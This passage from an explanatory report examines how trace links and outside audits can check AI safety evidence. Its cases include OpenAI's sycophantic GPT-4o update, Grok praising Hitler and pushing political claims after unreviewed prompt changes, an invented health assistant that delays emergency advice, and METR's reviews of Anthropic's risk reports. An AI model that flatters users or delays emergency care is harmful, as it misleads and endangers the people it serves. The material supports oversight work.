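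A correct trace matrix would have shown the gap, because the cell for sycophancy release tests would have been empty. Somebody would still have had to treat the empty cell as a reason to wait, and the managers who overruled the testers' doubts might have overruled that too. A weak test would have been worse than none, since it would have filled the cell and hidden the gap. OpenAI's more important reform was probably its decision to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

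Following links forward from the change wouldn't have helped much either. The April release notes mention memory, problem-solving and proactive conversation, none of which would have led anyone to a clause on flattery. The same difficulty came up in June 2025, when OpenAI released a version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of its answers. Nobody would have linked a requirement about answer length to one about harmful content, but automated monitoring detected more content that broke OpenAI's rules or might do so, and the company withdrew the version within a week.

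### Grok's prompt changes

In two incidents in 2025, xAI traced bad behaviour by its chatbot Grok to instructions rather than to the model. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

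A link from each prompt version to its approval would have been useful here. Software that compared the fingerprint of the prompt in use with that of the last approved one would have found a mismatch within minutes. A person with permission to change the prompt could still have done so, and perhaps switched off the comparison as well. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, adding checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and setting up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

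In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the model's instructions. The update was live for 16 hours and did not change the language model. Among other things, the instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. During those 16 hours, an evaluation of the model with its usual prompt could have passed with every version number correct. Only a test using the complete instructions assembled by the code would have matched what users saw.

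xAI's engineers searched for the cause by removing and varying lines of the prompt and watching how Grok's answers changed. A trace matrix might have shortened the search by showing which lines were new, but it couldn't have identified which of them did the damage, because that depended on how the model combined them with one another and with users' posts.

The faulty GPT-4o update lasted four days, the o4-mini version less than a week and the July change to Grok 16 hours. A team that reviews its links every fortnight could have missed all three. When harm happens this fast, a company depends on tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The links mostly help it notice which tests it lacks.

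### The health assistant after three changes

Suppose the health assistant now goes through a prompt edit, a model replacement and a policy rewrite, in that order. Each affects the five links in its emergency chain differently:

| Link | Prompt edit | Model replacement | Policy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clause to requirement | Holds | Holds | Someone must reread it |
| Requirement to instruction | Someone must reread it | Holds | Reread it if the requirement changes |
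| Instruction to evaluation | Check for gaps in the test | Check that the grading still works | Check the expected answers |
| Evaluation to result | Run the test again | Run the test again | Grade again if the expected answers change |
| Result to release decision | Needs a new approval | Needs a new approval | The committee may have to reconsider |

The prompt edit adds a sensible rule about medicines, like the one in the Opus 5 prompt. If a parent asks about a dose and gives neither the child's age nor weight, the assistant should ask for both. The edit doesn't change the emergency instruction. Then a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed some paracetamol tablets and asks how much is too much. The assistant asks for the child's age and weight before it mentions emergency services.

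As with the word limit, no existing link would have shown that this edit put the handling of emergencies at risk. The company does rerun the 200 emergency messages, since doing so takes little effort, and the assistant again passes 198. A reviewer finally compares the policy clause with the test messages and notices that they still leave out overdoses, so the team adds 20 messages about overdoses. The assistant fails nine of them, and the team changes the prompt so that the emergency instruction takes priority. Because the evaluation now has 220 messages, the team has to record later results under a new version of it.

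Next the supplier withdraws model 3.1, and the company moves to model 3.2 with the same prompt, so every result lapses. On the first run, the new model appears to fail 14 of the 220 messages, more than the old one did. A nurse reads the 14 replies and finds that only five are real failures. The other nine tell the user to "ring 112 now", which the grading software marked as wrong because it looks for the words "emergency services". The grading rule hadn't changed, but it had only ever worked for model 3.1's phrasing. If the new model had instead mentioned emergency services while advising people to wait, the software would have passed those replies and nobody would have had a reason to read them.

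Finally, the company rewrites its policies around a few broad values. The clause that its products must not delay emergency care is no longer a separate rule. Part of it moves into a value called "care", and under a new value the assistant should respect people's own decisions. In ten of the 220 messages, users describe chest pain and say they don't want to hear about ambulances, perhaps because they can't afford one. Under the old clause, the assistant had to tell them to call an ambulance anyway. Under the new values, it might be right to explain the danger and then help them find another way to get to hospital.

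The model, prompt and test messages are the same as the day before, so software that compares their fingerprints finds no differences. Someone still has to decide what the ten answers should be and record why. That decision could change the score by up to 4.5 percentage points, even though the model's replies stay the same.

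## What an auditor can conclude from trace links

An auditor visits the company behind the invented health assistant a week after the policy rewrite. The trace matrix has 2,000 links, every safety requirement has a test, and the safety committee has approved the current release, but it did so under the old policy. What the auditor can conclude depends on which of the four questions about a link somebody has checked, and when.

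| Question | What the trace matrix shows | What it cannot show | Check that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link exist? | Which requirements have a recorded test | Requirements nobody wrote and connections nobody noticed | Start from the policies, the hazards and the system's behaviour, and look for a matching row |
| Is it correct? | What somebody claimed | Whether the two items really have that relation | Two people read both items for a random sample of links |
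| Is it current? | The versions that somebody linked, if the company stored them | Whether users get those versions now, and whether an edit changed the meaning | Compare fingerprints with the running system, then replay a recent change |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | Which result the company relies on | Whether the test resembles what users do | Read the test, add harder cases and compare it with real conversations |

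Without these checks, the auditor knows only that somebody recorded a claim. The record still saves time, because the auditor can go straight to the emergency evaluation instead of searching for it among 200 others.

### What 59 correct links prove

Reading all 2,000 links at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, so the auditor draws a random sample. If a share e of the links is wrong, then

chance that n random links are all correct = (1 − e)^n

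If 5% or more of the recorded links were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59 would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds all 59 correct can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the recorded links are wrong.

| To show an error rate below | Random links that must all be correct | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
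| 2% | 149 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |

If one of the 59 links is wrong, the auditor can claim only that the error rate is below about 8%. Drawing another 34 links at that point, and passing the matrix if they are all correct, raises the risk of passing a matrix with a 5% error rate from just under 5% to 7.5%. One error in 93 links supports the 5% claim only if the auditor planned to check all 93 from the start.

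The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong link. An auditor who catches only 80% of them, like the reviewer in the planted-error example, would need to check 74 links instead of 59. The auditor should also draw the sample from a frozen copy of the full list, because a company that knew which links the auditor would check could correct those and leave the rest.

An error rate just below 5% still means almost 100 wrong links out of 2,000, and they may be the ones that matter most. If 40 links concern emergencies, a sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. The auditor should read all 40, which takes less than seven hours, and sample the rest. Even if only 5% of single links are wrong, the share of chains with at least one wrong link can be much higher.

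### Links that nobody recorded

A sample of recorded links, however large, can't include links that are missing. A company could even improve its audit result by deleting every doubtful link.

An auditor who samples the empty cells can still miss many links. A matrix of 50 safety requirements and 200 evaluations has 10,000 cells. Suppose 400 of them hold a link and 9,600 are empty. If the auditor checks 59 random empty cells and finds that all of them should be empty, nearly 5% of the empty cells could still be missing a link. That would be up to about 480 missing links, more than the company has recorded.

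Starting from the requirements is a better way to check the trace matrix. The auditor picks ten requirements, and two people who haven't seen the matrix list the instructions, tests and safeguards each one should have. They then compare their list with the matrix.

The auditor should also start from the system's behavior by reading a random sample of real conversations, marking every reply that could hurt someone, and looking for the requirement it breaks. This could reveal that the 60-word limit makes the assistant leave out emergency advice, a connection that none of the company's documents mention.

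All these results lapse when the system changes. If somebody edits the system prompt the next day, and 600 of the 2,000 links lead to it, about 41 of the 59 sampled links will be among the 1,400 that the edit didn't touch. Those 41 support an upper limit of about 7% for the 1,400. The auditor has no up-to-date evidence for the other 600 until somebody rereads them. Checking a fresh sample for each fortnightly release would take about 256 hours a year.

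### Replaying a change

An auditor can't be there for every release, but can find out how well the company handled a past one. A change-replay audit of the health assistant might go like this:

1. The auditor picks a recent change from the record of what went live, not from a list that the company has prepared. Here it is the prompt edit that makes the assistant ask for a child's age and weight before discussing a dose.
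2. A developer gets the old prompt, the new prompt and the trace matrix from the day before the edit, and lists the requirements that the edit affects.
3. A nurse and an engineer from outside the team make their own list. They also run every evaluation on both versions of the prompt and look for scores that moved.
4. The auditor checks when the company renewed its evidence for each affected requirement.
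5. The auditor counts the omissions and adds up the delays.

These are invented results, 30 days after the edit went live:

| Affected requirement | On the developer's list? | Did the company renew the evidence? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe doses | Yes | Yes, before release | None |
| No diagnoses | Yes | Yes | 4 days |
| Emergencies | No | Partly before release; overdose messages came later | 19 days |
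| Suicide risk | No | No | 30 days so far |
| Privacy | No | No | 30 days so far |

The developer found two of the five affected requirements. The five requirements lacked full evidence for a combined 83 of a possible 150 days.

The two requirements that nobody retested are easy to overlook. A teenager thinking of suicide might ask how much paracetamol is safe for a 14-year-old, and the assistant would now ask what the 14-year-old weighs. With this question, the company also collects children's personal details, which the privacy requirement covers. The nurse and the engineer may have missed other effects, so there were at least three omissions.

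A single replayed change may not be representative. Even if ten randomly chosen changes all went well, the company could still be mishandling up to 26% of its changes. To show a rate below 5%, the auditor would need 59 changes without a mistake, which is more than two years of fortnightly releases. If the auditor can replay only a few changes, it makes sense to include a prompt edit, a model replacement and a policy rewrite, because the company may handle one kind well and another badly.

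Software could produce another list to compare with the developer's. *Towards Automated Evidence Generation for Rapid and Continuous Software Certification* (Santos, Shokri and Mirakhorli) describes SHERLOCK, a tool that uses a model of the links a certification standard requires. When an item changes, SHERLOCK lists the claims that someone must revisit, the evidence that may no longer hold and the links that the change might affect. When somebody adds an item, it reports which required links are missing. It could report that the new rule on children's doses has no test, provided that the standard requires one. But it wouldn't flag the requirement on suicide risk under a standard that asks for one test per instruction. The paper presents early results and illustrates the tool on a satellite's control system.

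### Certifying a process or a product

Santos and colleagues give two reasons why certification guidelines call for trace links. When an auditor certifies a product, the links help show that its developers considered particular hazards and put safeguards in place. When an auditor certifies a process, they are indirect evidence that the developers followed good practice.

The difference between certifying a product and certifying a process matters more when the product changes quickly. A product certificate for the health assistant would cover model 3.2 with one version of the system prompt, and it would lapse at the next edit. A process certificate could last a year, but in that time the company would make 26 releases that the auditor hadn't seen. Any of them could be bad even if the company's process is good, and a careless company can still release a good version by luck.

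Process certificates and version-bound evidence can work together. An auditor could use replays to judge the process once or twice a year, while the company attaches new version-bound evidence to every release. A user who wants to know whether today's assistant handles overdoses needs the evidence for the current release, and the process certificate gives the user reason to believe that the company didn't skip the test.

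### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Critics of assurance documents often cite the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan in September 2006. It caught fire shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

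BAE Systems, the company in Arkley's survey, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety case audits that checked whether people had followed the process but ignored the engineering.

An AI company could repeat all of this. Its staff may believe a model is safe because the last one was, and then look for evidence to fill the matrix.

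Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's documents recorded the open hazards. Anyone who had looked for evidence that each hazard was closed would have found none for most of them. This doesn't excuse the Nimrod's safety case, but it suggests that trace links are useful when the person following them wants to find gaps and has the authority to stop the work.

Outsiders have recently used an AI company's safety documents in this way. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what the February edition said about AI speeding up AI research and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the results provided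 little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In audit terms, the conclusion was linked to the survey, but the survey was not sufficient evidence for it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, which it hadn't noticed earlier. A trace link from the risk to the classifiers would have looked fine throughout those eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because they reveal problems the company did not have to disclose. Such disclosures count in the reports' favour, but they depend on the company choosing to include bad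 news.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Outside checks on AI companies will soon be more common, at least formally. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

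The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. There are no penalties for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

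On this timetable, the companies will hire their auditors before the standards are due. If the standards require only a monitoring team and a written procedure, the auditors will be certifying a process and could repeat the mistake that Haddon-Cave criticised. To conclude anything about a particular model, they would need the right to read the underlying evidence, choose their own samples and replay changes that the company does not want to discuss.

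Anthropic has already given one evaluator much of this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

### What METR found in Anthropic's data

METR published two reviews on 5 November 2026, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, this is around 1,100 hours of work. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic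 gave it free access to AI models.

In its public report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

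An auditor who checked only the trace links would have found nothing wrong. The public statement was based on a real analysis, and the estimate of 1.97 was below the limit of 2. METR needed the underlying figures to see how close the estimate was to the limit, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's verdict appeared 113 days after 15 July.

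METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A trace matrix compiled from public documents would have no row for the unreleased models.

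A correct link can still lead to insufficient evidence, as the staff interviews and polls show. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. A link from the claim "AI speeds up our research" to the polls would be correct, but nobody could use the polls to work out how fast the models were improving.

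METR's access didn't settle the matter. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that different analyses of the benchmark trend gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR was like an auditor who reads all of the health assistant's test results but never sends it a message.

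What reviewers can check depends on their access. In an earlier METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers in that position can find a weak argument or an unsupported claim, but they may have no way to tell if the company has copied a figure wrongly or left out an inconvenient result.

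### What redaction prevents readers from checking

The public can't repeat most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

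A reader can learn from that table that certain evidence exists, but has to trust METR on whether it supports METR's conclusion. METR noted that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

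McCandlish may be right about that, so other people with access would have to do the checking. A second evaluator could examine the same data without seeing METR's conclusions first. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. Anthropic could also publish fingerprints of the redacted files. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal the evidence, but an investigator who obtained the files in 2028 could use them to confirm that the files were the ones METR saw.

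For the October review, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. A veto still weakens the evidence, even if a company never uses it, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked critical reviews.

### Testing the claims about AI traceability

An auditor can apply the same four questions to the claims that standards, researchers and toolmakers make about traceability in AI.

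| Claim | What an auditor could conclude if it holds | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The appliedAI Institute's guide: records can reconstruct "a complete model generation process" | Which data and settings produced model 3.2 | Whether model 3.2 meets any safety requirement |
| Article 12 of the EU's AI Act: logs give "a level of traceability of the functioning" | What the system did in recorded cases | Which requirement covered those cases, and whether anyone had tested it |
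| *ReqToCode*: broken links to withdrawn requirements stop the program from building | Code no longer refers to requirements that the company has deleted | Whether the code does what the remaining requirements say |
| Cilla Ugarte and colleagues: each check carries identifiers leading back to a policy | Why somebody thought the check was relevant | Whether that reason is good and the check covers the whole policy |

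An auditor can test the first two claims by choosing an old version or an incident and asking the company to reconstruct it. The scheme by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also gives the auditor a stated reason, which the auditor can dispute.

"Full traceability" is too vague for an auditor to test. A better statement for the health assistant would be: "On 4 May, for model 3.2 with prompt version 14, an outside auditor read all 40 emergency links and 59 random others and found no errors. When we replayed our last prompt edit, we found that we had missed three of the five affected requirements." The second sentence might alarm a customer, but the customer could ask what the company has done about the missed requirements.
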